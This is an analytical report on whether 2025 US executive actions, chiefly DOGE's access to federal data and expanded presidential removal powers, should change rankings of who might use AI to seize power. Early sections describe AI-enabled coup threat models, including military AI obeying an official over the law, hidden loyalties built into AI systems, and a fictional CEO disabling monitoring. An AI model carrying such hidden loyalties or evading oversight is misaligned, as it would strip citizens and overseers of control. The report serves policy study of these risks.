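# How US executive actions in 2025 affected rankings of who might use AI to concentrate power

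## What these rankings are, and where they stood before 2025

Researchers and company executives who write about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often consider whether a small group could use it to take political power or make their existing power permanent. Many also indicate who that group would probably be. Some name the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), others a US president or the head of an AI company. Several events in the United States in 2025 were relevant to that judgement. President Donald Trump claimed wider control of the executive branch and created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), whose staff gained access to federal data systems. Large technology companies also drew closer to the government. Did these events give good reason to rank US presidents, officials or company heads higher among those who might use AI to concentrate power? Did the people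 who publish such rankings change them, and if so, were these events the reason?

### AI-enabled power concentration

AI-enabled power concentration is the use of AI by a small group to gain large, unchecked power over everyone else. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, uses a stricter definition that covers only outcomes in which a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future. Even a successful seizure of the US government would not meet that definition, because no single government makes every important decision today. The looser definition suits a comparison of actors better because it includes cases such as a president who uses AI to escape the control of courts and Congress and so holds unchecked power over one country.

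The main argument that AI makes it easier to concentrate power is that it could replace people whose cooperation is now needed. Large undertakings have always needed many willing people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. People can refuse, leak or resign, and anyone who wants to seize a state has to persuade enough of them not to. 80,000 Hours expects capable AI workforces to remove much of that dependence. In an AI-enabled coup, someone seizes power over a state by using AI to do work that once needed many human supporters. This could happen if military AI systems obeyed a particular official instead of the law, which would favour a head of state. It could also happen if a developer built hidden loyalty to one person into systems that the government later adopted, which would favour the head or a senior executive of a leading AI company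 (a "lab leader"). Finally, an actor with a large advantage in hacking could take over many military systems at once.

Which actor ranks first matters in practice because a remedy aimed at one actor can strengthen another. 80,000 Hours gives the example of government oversight of AI companies, which would make it harder for a company to seize power but could make it easier for government officials to do so.

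### Explicit and implicit rankings

A ranking is explicit if the author states an order. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), for example, Dario Amodei places China's ruling party first. Most rankings are implicit, so the reader has to infer the order. An author might describe one danger at length and another in a footnote, or recommend a policy that makes sense only if one actor is safer than another.

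A fictional scenario is poor evidence of what its author thinks most likely, because it only shows what the author thinks possible. In one scenario in the 80,000 Hours profile, executives of a fictional US company, Apex AI, come to dominate a government council and, through it, most of the world. This doesn't show that the organisation ranks American executives above the CCP, since it states that the companies and institutions are made up and that it has no real actors in mind.

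Even an explicit ranking can be ambiguous, since "most dangerous" may mean most likely to try to seize power, most likely to succeed, or most harmful if successful. The table uses invented numbers for three imaginary actors to show how much rankings based on these meanings can differ. The chance of a seizure is the chance that an actor tries multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. Expected harm is the chance of a seizure multiplied by the harm a seizure would cause.

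| | Foreign autocrat | Elected head of government | Lab leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of trying | 60% | 20% | 5% |
| Chance of success after trying | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| Harm after success (0 to 10) | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| Chance of a seizure | 3% | 4% | 2% |
| Expected harm | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

The autocrat is the most likely to try to seize power and would do the most harm. The lab leader has the best chance of succeeding, and the elected leader is the most likely to both try and succeed. Suppose an event leads an observer to raise the elected leader's chance of trying from 20% to 30%. That leader's chance of seizing power then rises to 6% and the expected harm to 0.30, equal to the autocrat's. An observer who ranks actors only by the worst outcome has no reason to change the ranking. Two people can therefore agree about what happened in 2025 but disagree about whether it should change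 a ranking.

### Means, motive and opportunity

One rough way to judge an actor is to ask whether it has the tools to take power (means), whether it wants power (motive) and whether anything would stop it (opportunity). The assumptions behind Alex Kastner's fictional *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025) show how the three fit together. In the story, a chief executive secretly trains his company's AI systems to serve him. His means are the company's commanding lead over rivals and AI systems that reliably take on the goals their developers give them. For motive, the story simply assumes that he is power-hungry, and Kastner leaves readers to decide how doubtful that is. His opportunity comes from weak oversight. He has monitoring switched off on the pretext of a hunt for spies, and nobody can test the systems well enough to discover whom they really serve.

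Kastner wrote the scenario for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its members put the chance that a CEO uses AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, if AI itself does not take over first. This estimate is unusually specific, but it covers only CEOs, so it doesn't rank them against other actors. Kastner added that the head of state of the US or China could play the same role.

The three questions also help in interpreting political events, because an event may be relevant to one question and barely relevant to the others. For instance, access to government databases adds to an official's means, but it is much weaker evidence about what the official wants.

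### The baseline of 2024

Two long essays from 2024 show the view that put authoritarian states first. One is *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page monograph that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published online in June. He was little known before then, and according to Fortune (2025) it made him prominent almost overnight. Aschenbrenner (2024) predicted that AI would reach superintelligence, meaning abilities far beyond those of the smartest humans, by about 2030.

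Aschenbrenner made the case against China in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*. It argued that superintelligent systems would compress decades of military research into a few years, so a lead of a year or two could be as decisive as the US-led coalition's technological advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War. China could compete by building power stations and data centres faster than the US and by stealing American algorithms. A dictator who won the race could then replace police and soldiers with obedient machines and screen every citizen for dissent. Past dictatorships all ended, but this one might not, because coups and uprisings depend on people whom the regime would no longer need. Aschenbrenner was more cautious about motive, admitting to not knowing the CCP's intentions and relying on the party's record, including the detention of a million Uyghurs, the suppression of Hong Kong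 and mass surveillance.

Aschenbrenner also saw a danger from Americans. A later chapter raises the possibility that the heads of private AI companies could "literally coup the US government" without help from their employees, most of whom AI would have replaced by then. To prevent this, Aschenbrenner proposed bringing the development of superintelligence under the US government. Aschenbrenner observed that the US military could already seize power if it wanted to, but is restrained by courts, laws, checks and norms (generals who refuse illegal orders, for example) that have held for hundreds of years. The special governance arrangements of AI companies, by contrast, had collapsed the first time anyone tested them.

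Aschenbrenner implicitly ranks China first, then lab leaders, then the US government. He places the government low because he assumes a president or official would have little opportunity to turn the project to personal ends, since American institutions would stop them. He wanted further safeguards, including a role for Congress and Senate confirmation of key officials, and complained that hardly anyone had worked out how the checks would operate. But his argument still depends on the existing institutions holding. By his own reasoning, evidence that they were weakening would count against this order, even if nothing changed in China.

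Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, took a similar position in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) but wrote less about war. He expected AI to improve propaganda and surveillance, both tools of autocrats, and called AI-powered authoritarianism "too terrible to contemplate". He recommended an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, scale up quickly and deny its adversaries advanced chips. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits with countries that supported it. Amodei mentioned China as a country that trade had failed to liberalise, and described a new Cold War with an authoritarian bloc.

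This ranking is also implicit. The entente strategy gives the strongest AI to democratic governments, which makes sense only if they are the safer holders of it. Amodei acknowledged recent democratic backsliding, in which elected governments gradually weaken elections, courts, legislatures or civil liberties, and treated the contest between democracy and autocracy inside each country as a problem in its own right. But he hoped that free information would favour democracy once democracies led in AI, and he did not rank US leaders or AI companies among the threats.

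Other people had already worried about the same actors. In 2017, OpenAI's founders were negotiating over a new for-profit structure, and Elon Musk, who became the first leader of DOGE in 2025, wanted to run it. Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk that the proposed terms could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", as quoted by ABC News. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence.) In the same email, reproduced in Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, they wrote that OpenAI's goal was partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that they and Musk all feared one under Demis Hassabis, the head of the rival laboratory DeepMind. They also questioned the motives of Sam Altman, who later became OpenAI's chief executive.

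These emails come from a negotiation, and OpenAI (2024) published its account of the dispute while Musk was suing the company, so the selection favors OpenAI. They are still good evidence that people inside the industry saw lab leaders as possible dictators seven years before the essays of 2024. They also worried about China. In July 2017 Musk forwarded a news article about Beijing's plans for AI and warned that the Chinese would do "whatever it takes" to obtain OpenAI's work.

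The clearest warning about the US itself before 2025 came from Forethought, a research organisation that later ranked routes to AI-enabled coups. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, came out on 3 December 2024, between the presidential election and the inauguration. Davidson and Hadshar examined plans of the kind Aschenbrenner favoured and judged that merging Western AI development into one project would probably do more harm than good, because of the risk of a coup in the US. A single project would have no competitor able to expose hidden loyalties in its systems and no commercial need to sell its best models to anyone else. It would also work more closely with the government, as there is only one president to deal with.

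Davidson and Hadshar disagreed with Aschenbrenner mainly about opportunity. They asked what would stop such a project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had enormous power, and had seen no plan that seemed nearly robust enough. They also left open whether to prefer a world where the US is more likely both to beat China and to become a dictatorship, or one where both are less likely. Their conclusion, which they called very uncertain, is about how to organise AI development and does not rank actors. Still, people writing on this subject took the possibility of a US dictatorship seriously before DOGE existed.

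### A test for whether a ranking shifted

Because rankings were already mixed before 2025, a text from 2025 or 2026 that warns of an American coup does not by itself show a change. A shift in ranking can be attributed to the events only if the same author or organisation gives a different order in dated texts from before and after them, and names the events as a reason. A different order from a new author is weaker evidence, since that person may have held the view for years. The stated reason matters because AI systems also improved in 2025 and researchers developed new arguments about hidden loyalties, either of which could raise lab leaders in a ranking regardless of politics.

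Publication dates do not always show whether a view predates 2025. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* warns that secrecy would concentrate power. Daniel Kokotajlo published it in April 2025, three months after the order that created DOGE, but he says it had been in a drafts folder for a year. Forethought's note dates from December, but the organisation updated it in March 2025, so some of its present wording may be newer.

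The test will also miss some real shifts. An executive whose company needs the US government's goodwill has a reason not to name the president, and researchers may hold back too. 80,000 Hours advises people who work on the problem to use less adversarial language, partly because drawing attention to the risk could provoke those who stand to gain from it. An author who doesn't mention DOGE may have thought about it a good deal, but readers can't tell from the published text.

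## The Department of Government Efficiency and access to federal data

Trump created DOGE on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, through Executive Order 14158, *Establishing and Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency"* (Federal Register, 2025). The order renamed an existing technology office, the United States Digital Service, as the United States DOGE Service, and set up a temporary organisation within it, due to close on 4 July 2026. The stated purpose was to modernise federal technology and make the government more efficient. Musk, who led DOGE for its first four months, wanted to go further and cut $2 trillion from federal spending, mostly by shrinking the workforce. By the time Nolan (2025) described the order in *Elon Musk's DOGE given access to a trove of unclassified data*, Musk was already calling that figure a best case.

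The executive order required each agency head to set up a "DOGE Team" of at least four employees and, as far as the law allowed, give DOGE "full and prompt access to all unclassified agency records, software systems, and IT systems". It overrode earlier executive orders and regulations that might have blocked this access. A president cannot override a statute this way, and most of the lawsuits that followed relied on one, the Privacy Act of 1974, which limits how agencies disclose personal records, even to each other.

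DOGE staff soon gained access to several of the government's largest collections of personal data. At the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, they had access to records on tens of millions of federal employees, retirees and job applicants. The records include background checks, medical files and bank details, according to *Judge* (Rogelberg 2026), a Fortune article on a later court ruling. DOGE staff also gained access to systems at the Treasury and the Department of Education, whose student loan records cover borrowers' income, taxes and citizenship, as well as their relatives' finances. At the Social Security Administration (SSA), a team of about ten people worked with data that included the Numident, the master database of Social Security numbers.

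On 20 March 2025 Trump signed another order, the White House's *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos* (2025). It extended the access to agency systems that the January order had given DOGE to any federal official whom the president or an agency head designated to work on waste and fraud. It authorised agencies to share and consolidate unclassified records, and it gave agency heads 30 days to rescind guidance that prevented this. It also called for "unfettered access" to data from every state programme that receives federal money.

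### The lawsuits and the government's corrections

On the day Trump signed that order, Ellen Hollander, a federal judge in Maryland, temporarily barred DOGE from personal data at the SSA in a case that unions and a retirees' group had brought in February. She compared DOGE's near-unlimited access to hitting a fly with a sledgehammer, according to Michigan Public's *The Trump administration admits even more ways DOGE accessed sensitive personal data* (2026). Her preliminary injunction in April limited DOGE staff to anonymised data, which they could see only after training and vetting. The Fourth Circuit appeals court left the injunction in place, but the Supreme Court suspended it on 6 June 2025 while the appeal continued.

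The full Fourth Circuit vacated the injunction in April 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Limits on Social Security Data Access Vacated on Appeal* (2026), the majority held that the plaintiffs had not shown they would probably suffer irreparable harm without it. The majority considered only the evidence that Hollander had when she issued the injunction, and did not settle whether DOGE's access was legal.

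On 16 January 2026 the government filed a "Notice of Corrections to the Record", admitting that some of what it had told Hollander was inaccurate or incomplete. The plaintiffs' lawyer in *AFSCME v. SSA* forwarded the notice to the appeals court (Swift, 2026). It covers events in March 2025 that the SSA said it discovered only in a review that autumn. On 3 March a member of the DOGE team emailed an encrypted file to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and copied in Steve Davis, a senior DOGE adviser. The SSA could not open the file, but believed it contained the names and addresses of about 1,000 people. From 7 to 17 March, team members shared data through Cloudflare, an outside service that the agency had not approved for this use. The agency could not determine what they had shared or whether it was still there. On the morning of 24 March, four days after Hollander's order, one member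 was still searching the Numident. The agency ended the team's access at about noon and told the court that day that it had done so.

Also on 24 March, a team member sent a signed "Voter Data Agreement" to a political advocacy group. The group wanted help analysing state voter rolls to find evidence of fraud and overturn election results in certain states. The SSA had seen no evidence that its data reached the group. It referred the matter to a federal watchdog as a possible breach of the Hatch Act, which bars federal employees from using their jobs for political activity.

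The notice is strong evidence because the government was correcting its own earlier statements, which likely helped its opponents. But it describes the conduct of a few people, and the government had found no sign that anyone outside the DOGE team knew about the agreement. Hollander has since opened an inquiry into whether DOGE disobeyed her orders, and in June 2026 she refused the government's request to stop the inquiry (Hollander 2026, *AFSCME v. Social Security Administration*).

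Other cases have had mixed results. The government won a lawsuit over Treasury payment data in March 2026 because the judge found that the unions had not challenged a "final agency action", the kind of decision that the relevant law lets courts review. In a case about the Department of Labor and two other agencies, neither side has won outright. The clearest ruling against the government came on 20 October 2026, when Judge Denise Cote found that OPM had broken two provisions of the Privacy Act, one on disclosing records and one on keeping them secure. Many of the DOGE staff had left the government before the ruling, and OPM had withdrawn their access, according to *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful* (Trujillo, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group involved in the case. Cote has yet to decide on a remedy.

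DOGE had shut down by late 2025, according to *DOGE's official July 4 expiration date leaves a lasting legacy* (Williams, 2026). The temporary organisation formally expired on 4 July 2026, claiming savings of $215 billion, about 11% of Musk's original target. Under the terms of the January order, this expiry did not end the order's other provisions, including the right of access to agency systems. Much about DOGE is still unknown. In October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to review an order that could reveal how much power DOGE had over dismissals and spending cuts.

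### How access to data could become power

Data gives officials power over people only if someone acts on it. Officials must first collect the records and link those about the same person. They or their software then choose whom to act against, and staff carry out the decision. Anyone who wanted to use the data unlawfully might also have to replace staff who refused.

Court rulings and the government's own filings leave little doubt that DOGE, a small group led from the White House, could read records that agencies had held for decades, and that some of its members had access at several agencies. Chuck Borges, the chief data officer of the Social Security Administration until August 2025, alleged that DOGE staff copied a live version of the Social Security database to a cloud server that lacked independent security controls. The dataset covered more than 300 million Americans.

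The best-documented case of linking is SAVE, a DHS system that Congress created in 1986 to check the immigration status of people applying for benefits. An agency generally searched SAVE for one person at a time, using an immigration number, and could not ordinarily verify the citizenship of anyone born in the United States. The D.C. Circuit's *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026) describes how SAVE changed in 2025, after Trump ordered DHS to help election officials check voters' citizenship. A state can now upload a list of voters with their names, birth dates and full or partial Social Security numbers. DHS sends the list to the SSA, which compares each entry with its records and reports whether the details match and whether the person is a citizen, foreign-born or dead. If the state supplied only a partial number and the SSA finds a match, DHS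 receives the full number for its own records.

DOGE helped combine the two agencies' data. One of its engineers, Aram Moghaddassi, worked at DHS and the SSA at the same time and obtained access to SAVE in March 2025. The administration has also taken steps to share Medicaid and IRS data with DHS, though a court has blocked most of the tax sharing for now. POGO, a federal government watchdog, argued that the order on information silos served deportation and had little to do with efficiency.

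SAVE also performs a simple kind of automated selection. By September 2026 it had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 of them, about 0.04%, as possible noncitizens, according to government figures reported in NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026). Some of those people were citizens, because the system cannot confirm the status of certain naturalised Americans, and the government had not released an error rate. A district judge blocked the new version in June 2026 for violating privacy law, but the Supreme Court let it resume in September while the case continues. A flag has no effect until officials act on it. In Texas, county election officials had to follow up on the 2,724 people flagged out of 18 million.

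DOGE's searches found less than its staff claimed. In spring 2025 Antonio Gracias, an investor who worked with DOGE at the SSA, spoke of thousands of noncitizens in a handful of states. By the end of April he was telling reporters that DOGE had referred 57 cases for prosecution, and that the people involved "may or may not have voted".

In January 2025 a former Digital Service employee wondered whether DOGE's engineers would use federal data "to track down opponents", Nolan reported. The documented searches were instead for fraud and for people who were in the country or on the voter rolls illegally, although one DOGE employee signed an agreement with a group that wanted to overturn election results.

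Some evidence suggests that the administration pushed aside staff who refused. Borges says the SSA retaliated against him for raising concerns and forced him to resign. Ithildin's *The Correction*, an anonymous account that cites a Senate minority report and whistleblower filings, gives two more cases. David Lebryk, a career Treasury official, reportedly resigned because he would not give DOGE the access it demanded. At the SSA, the career technology chief Greg Pearre refused to record more than 6,300 living immigrants as dead. Recording them as dead could have cut them off from benefits and bank accounts. According to the same account, officials removed him from his office and the agency added the names anyway. This account is weaker evidence than the court filings, but even if every detail is right, other people, not AI, did what these officials would not do.

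### The AI tools DOGE used

Less is certain about DOGE's use of AI than about its use of data. *100 Days of DOGE* (Larkin, 2025) collected the reports of AI use from DOGE's first months, and officials have confirmed only a few. The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and purchasing, gave 1,500 employees a chatbot called GSAi, though work on the chatbot had begun under President Biden. The Army confirmed that it used a tool called CamoGPT to search its records for references to diversity programmes.

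Other reports relied on unnamed sources. The Washington Post reported that DOGE put sensitive Department of Education data into AI software to review the department's spending. In February 2025 OPM told all federal employees to list five things they had done that week. NBC reported that a large language model would read the answers to decide whose work was essential, which Musk denied. Reuters reported that Trump administration officials had told some employees that DOGE was using AI to search at least one agency's communications for hostility to Trump. Organisations that work with the Environmental Protection Agency gave their own staff a similar warning about calls with the agency. The agency confirmed that it was looking at AI to make its administration more efficient. It denied using AI in personnel decisions made with DOGE, but that denial does not cover monitoring for other purposes.

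Larkin also lists AutoRIF, a program for mass dismissals whose code DOGE staff apparently edited. The Defense Department developed the program more than 20 years ago, so it probably has little in common with current AI. The confirmed tools did ordinary office work such as answering questions and searching documents. Monitoring staff for disloyalty would be more relevant to power concentration, since it could identify the people most likely to refuse an order, but the evidence that this happened is much weaker.

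### What critics feared, and the replies

In February 2025, Salvaggio's *Anatomy of an AI Coup* argued that a coup was already under way inside federal agencies, and that AI didn't need to work well for it to succeed. AI only had to seem like a plausible substitute for civil servants long enough to get them dismissed. Their knowledge would leave with them, and whoever wrote the instructions for the chatbot that replaced them could then use the agency for any purpose. When the systems failed, the government would depend on the companies that built them. Salvaggio would consider the coup complete when an automated system made the spending decisions that belong to Congress.

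DOGE's defenders gave a more ordinary explanation. Musk told Fox News that government databases "don't talk to each other", that this was the biggest vulnerability for fraud, and that reconciling them was painful but necessary. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on information silos made the same case. The problem is real. Even DOGE's critics accept that agencies share data badly, and officials need to compare records to find duplicate payments.

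But efficiency does not explain everything DOGE did. In the OPM case, the government argued that DOGE staff needed personal records to modernise the workforce. Cote found no evidence that modernisation was the reason for granting access, and noted that earlier modernisation projects had been carried out without such records. Efficiency also does not explain an agreement with a group trying to overturn elections. This evidence still falls far short of showing that a coup was in progress, because officials can break privacy law through haste or indifference. Salvaggio was right that the administration would dismiss many civil servants while promoting AI as a way to fill the gaps. Thomas Shedd, a former Tesla engineer who ran technology services at the GSA, told staff that a smaller government was a "huge opportunity" for automation. But Congress's spending decisions have not been transferred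 to a machine, which is the outcome Salvaggio made the test of success.

Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue in *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* that replacing civil servants with AI would concentrate power, a concern that applies even if the AI works well. A new president's orders change little until civil servants alter what they do, and their numbers and long careers slow that change. Replacing tens of thousands of them is a huge undertaking, but if AI systems did their jobs, a president could redirect a welfare programme or an immigration agency by changing one instruction. Laws always leave room for interpretation, and that discretion, now spread among many people, would pass to whoever controlled the systems.

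Schneier, a security expert, and Sanders, a data scientist, did not oppose AI in government, but they warned that the faster control it offered would also be available to an authoritarian leader. They called efficiency a worthy aim and noted that the Biden administration had disclosed more than 2,000 AI applications in development. They also accepted that faster control could help a new government do what its voters wanted. Supporters of unitary executive theory, who hold that the Constitution gives the president control of the whole executive branch, might welcome it for that reason.

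A later assessment suggests that DOGE may have delayed that outcome. Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) argues that DOGE made it harder for agencies to adopt AI. The government had only recently begun to hire people with AI skills in large numbers. About a quarter of its AI-specific job listings dated from 2024 or later, so many of the new staff were still on probation when the dismissals began and were easy to remove. DOGE also closed 18F, a small technology unit that had spent years trying to modernise agencies, and DOGE's handling of personal data made officials more wary of sharing it. Employees who saw AI as a threat to their jobs had good reason to stall or quietly block AI projects.

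Brookings presents this as a likely effect and did not measure how much adoption slowed. If it is right, civil servants were still resisting change as Schneier and Sanders described, and AI had not yet weakened that resistance. This doesn't refute their argument, which is about what happens once AI does the work, or fully answer Salvaggio, who expected the systems to be bad. But Salvaggio also expected agencies to become dependent on these systems, which is harder to reconcile with agencies struggling to adopt AI at all.

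### Musk's double role

While he led DOGE, Musk also owned xAI, which develops the Grok models, so he was both a government official and the leader of an AI lab. Other Musk companies, including Tesla and SpaceX, depended on federal regulators or contracts, and DOGE was cutting some of the agencies that regulated them. Democratic minority staff on a Senate subcommittee estimated that the cuts could spare Musk and his companies more than $2 billion in potential liabilities.

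The political scientist Allison Stanger was most concerned about the data. In *DOGE threat*, she argued that government records would give an AI company information it could not get from the internet. People online say what they intend or want others to believe, while tax, Medicare and payment records show what they did over decades. The records also cover people who never go online. A company that trained its models on them might predict the effects of a policy or the movement of markets far better than its rivals, and sell that ability to governments and businesses. In *Efficiency − or empire?*, Stanger added that such a company could model how people vote.

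The White House press secretary said that data collected by DOGE was not being used to train Musk's models. Stanger replied that some DOGE staff also worked for Musk's companies, so the data could have reached those companies through them, and that Grok's answer did not clearly rule out training on it. That answer is very weak evidence, because chatbots can't reliably report what they were trained on. The overlapping jobs show that a transfer was possible but not that it took place.

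The January 2026 corrections do not mention xAI or model training, so they do not directly support Stanger's suspicion. They do show that DOGE staff moved Social Security data outside approved systems without the agency's knowledge, and that the agency could not trace some of it afterwards, which makes an official denial less reassuring. Stanger's estimate of the data's value is untested, since no one has publicly shown how much a leading model would gain from such records. Musk's control over DOGE lasted only about four months, and he later broke with Trump.

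### Means and opportunity

DOGE gave the president and federal officials more means to concentrate power. They gained quick access to records that agencies had previously kept separate, and SAVE's working link between Social Security and immigration records outlasted DOGE. The evidence that Musk gained similar means through xAI is much weaker, because it consists of access and a conflict of interest, with no known transfer of data.

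The evidence on opportunity is mixed. Hollander's first order led the SSA to cut off the DOGE team within four days, and the government later disclosed violations that its opponents could not have discovered. The Senate Finance Committee's chairman and senior minority member jointly demanded an explanation from the SSA. But the Supreme Court restored DOGE's access before any court had decided whether that access was lawful, and Cote's ruling came 21 months after OPM first shared its records. The plaintiffs are still asking for any copies that DOGE staff kept to be deleted, according to Federal News Network's *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (2026). Courts could eventually end DOGE's access to the data but may not be able to recover what it had already taken.

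The evidence has much less to do with advanced AI. SAVE compares names, dates and numbers, which computers could do long before language models existed. An AI-enabled coup would need few human supporters, but DOGE needed people throughout, from the agency heads who opened their systems to the engineers who searched them. Some officials resigned, including Borges, who also told the public what he had seen. Their experience is evidence of how this administration treated people who objected, but only weak evidence of what officials could do with AI capable of replacing those people, because DOGE had no such AI in 2025.

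## Claims of presidential control and how AI could enforce them

DOGE needed officials to cooperate, and some refused. In 2025 the Trump administration claimed that the Constitution lets the president dismiss officials who resist, even if laws protect their jobs. Even if that claim is right, a president cannot know what nearly three million employees are doing. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that AI could solve this practical problem for any president.

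### Unitary executive theory

Unitary executive theory is based on Article II of the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to the president. Steven Calabresi and Christopher Yoo, two of the theory's leading defenders, conclude that the president can "remove and direct all lower-level officials who exercise executive power" (quoted in *Does the Unitary Executive Theory Legitimize DOGE?*, Harvard Undergraduate Law Review).

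In a weaker version of the claim to presidential control, the president can fire the head of an agency for any reason, but Congress may protect the officials below because they still answer to someone the president can fire. In the stronger version, the president can also fire those officials, and perhaps ordinary civil servants, even if Congress has passed laws protecting them.

Neither version determines how much power the executive branch has. A president could control every customs officer and still have no authority to set a tariff. In 2019 Trump said Article II gave him "the right to do whatever I want as president", which goes far beyond the theory. The theory also doesn't let a president put anyone they like in charge of an agency. The Harvard Undergraduate Law Review essay argues that the theory could justify firing the head of the Social Security Administration, but not putting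 Musk in charge, because the Senate had never confirmed him.

### The claims of 2025 in the courts

In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. A statute allowed a president to remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", none of which Trump alleged. He cited Article II of the Constitution and told them that keeping them would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He also dismissed dozens of officials with similar protections from other independent commissions.

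One of the two, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. She relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case in which the Supreme Court had ruled against President Franklin Roosevelt for firing an FTC commissioner. On 29 June 2026 the Court overruled that precedent by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that officials who exercise executive power do so on the president's behalf, so the president must be able to remove them at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that members of dozens of commissions have probably lost their protection too. Congress could respond by taking powers away from these agencies, but Justice Neil Gorsuch noted that it might need enough votes to override a veto.

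The three dissenters objected that the Constitution never mentions removal and that early American writers disagreed about it. The Regulatory Review's *Article II Removal Power and the Roberts Court's Reckless Hubris* (2026) accuses Roberts of choosing his historical evidence to fit the result. Even so, lower courts now have to follow the decision.

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, is an exception. On the same day, the Court ruled against Trump in a case about his attempt to fire Lisa Cook, one of the bank's governors. The Congressional Research Service describes this decision as upholding the governors' protection from removal because of the bank's distinct history. In *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, Bomboy (2026) calls it a narrow ruling that the administration had not let Cook argue her case.

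The Court did not decide whether a president can fire lower-level officials, and the administration has mostly lost on this point so far. In July 2025 the Justice Department dismissed Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor in New York, in an email that cited Article II. By law, the government could remove her only for a reason related to the efficiency of the service, and after giving her notice and a chance to respond. Furman (2026) ruled in October in *Comey v. United States Department of Justice* that the dismissal was unlawful and that *Slaughter* did not change this. The department plans to appeal, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ defends Maurene Comey's firing; Judge Furman rules it unlawful* (2026). Lawfare reported that another district judge rejected a general power to remove officials at this level.

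The board that hears federal employees' appeals took the opposite view in a case about two fired immigration judges. That case is now before an appeals court. In December 2026 a federal judge let another immigration judge's challenge go ahead (Wagner, 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge*). The Supreme Court may have to settle the question.

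The administration has also tried to make civil servants easier to dismiss by reclassifying their jobs. On the day he returned to office, Trump revived a 2020 plan that President Biden had revoked. The plan created a job category, now called Schedule Policy/Career, for career staff whose work influences policy. The Economic Policy Institute reports that the final rule, issued in February 2026, could apply to about 50,000 people, or 2% of the federal workforce, and that it lists "subversion of presidential directives" among the grounds for quick removal. Agencies, instead of the independent Office of Special Counsel, will enforce the bans on political discrimination and whistleblower retaliation in these jobs, according to OPM (2026).

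In June 2026 Trump ordered agencies to move about 8,000 employees into the new category within a week (Wagner, 2026, *Trump's edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry*). A lawsuit against the scheme is pending. Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026) argues that the scheme strips career staff of protections that Congress made mandatory.

The fourth claim was about emergency powers. In February 2025 Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to impose tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China. In April he declared another over the trade deficit and imposed tariffs of at least 10% on imports from almost every trading partner. No president had used the act for tariffs since Congress passed it in 1977. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled, six to three, that the act did not authorise the tariffs. The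 Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains that the act lets a president "regulate" imports, but the majority held that this does not include taxing them. The dissenters thought it did.

The tariffs stayed in force during the lawsuits, the earliest for about a year. The government had collected more than $130 billion by the time of the ruling and imposed replacement tariffs under a different law within hours, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. The ruling stopped one use of emergency powers, but the tariff policy continued.

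Overall, in 2026 the Supreme Court gave the president more control over people inside the executive branch, but refused to let him take a power over taxation that Congress had not given him. The distinction between control over the executive branch and the scope of its powers is also central to Rozenshtein's argument.

### Rozenshtein's five mechanisms

*The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein 2025) argues that human limitations have restrained presidents more than the law has, and that AI will remove those limitations. Four of the five mechanisms it describes expand what a president can do, and the fifth gives the president control over how the executive branch does it. Rozenshtein gave the lecture at the University of Toledo in October 2025, before either Supreme Court decision.

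Courts usually defer to presidents in emergencies, and Congress has passed laws, including the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), that give presidents extra powers once they declare an emergency. These powers were tolerable because wars and crises ended. Rozenshtein expects AI to make attacks on power grids and banks so easy that the threat becomes permanent. In his example, a president responds to such an attack by monitoring all network traffic and screening financial transactions. The monitoring continues even though the crisis passes within 48 hours.

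The tariff decision slightly weakens this part of the argument, because Rozenshtein had cited the tariffs as an example of emergency power. But the Court ruled on the meaning of "regulate", and IEEPA still lets a president investigate and block certain foreign transactions, which is closer to what he describes. A better objection is that AI may not make much difference here. Rozenshtein counted more than 40 national emergencies already in force, so the old limit had largely disappeared without AI.

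**Near-total enforcement.** The US has so many laws and regulations that officials have to choose which violations to pursue. Congress sets harsh penalties assuming that officials will ignore most minor cases. If AI could detect every violation, a shortage of investigators would no longer protect people from those penalties. The Constitution tells the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed", and Rozenshtein thinks a president could argue that this clause permits, or even requires, total enforcement. Total enforcement might also survive equal protection and due process challenges if the system were accurate and treated identical cases the same way. He imagines software that identifies everyone who has overstayed a visa and starts proceedings against them.

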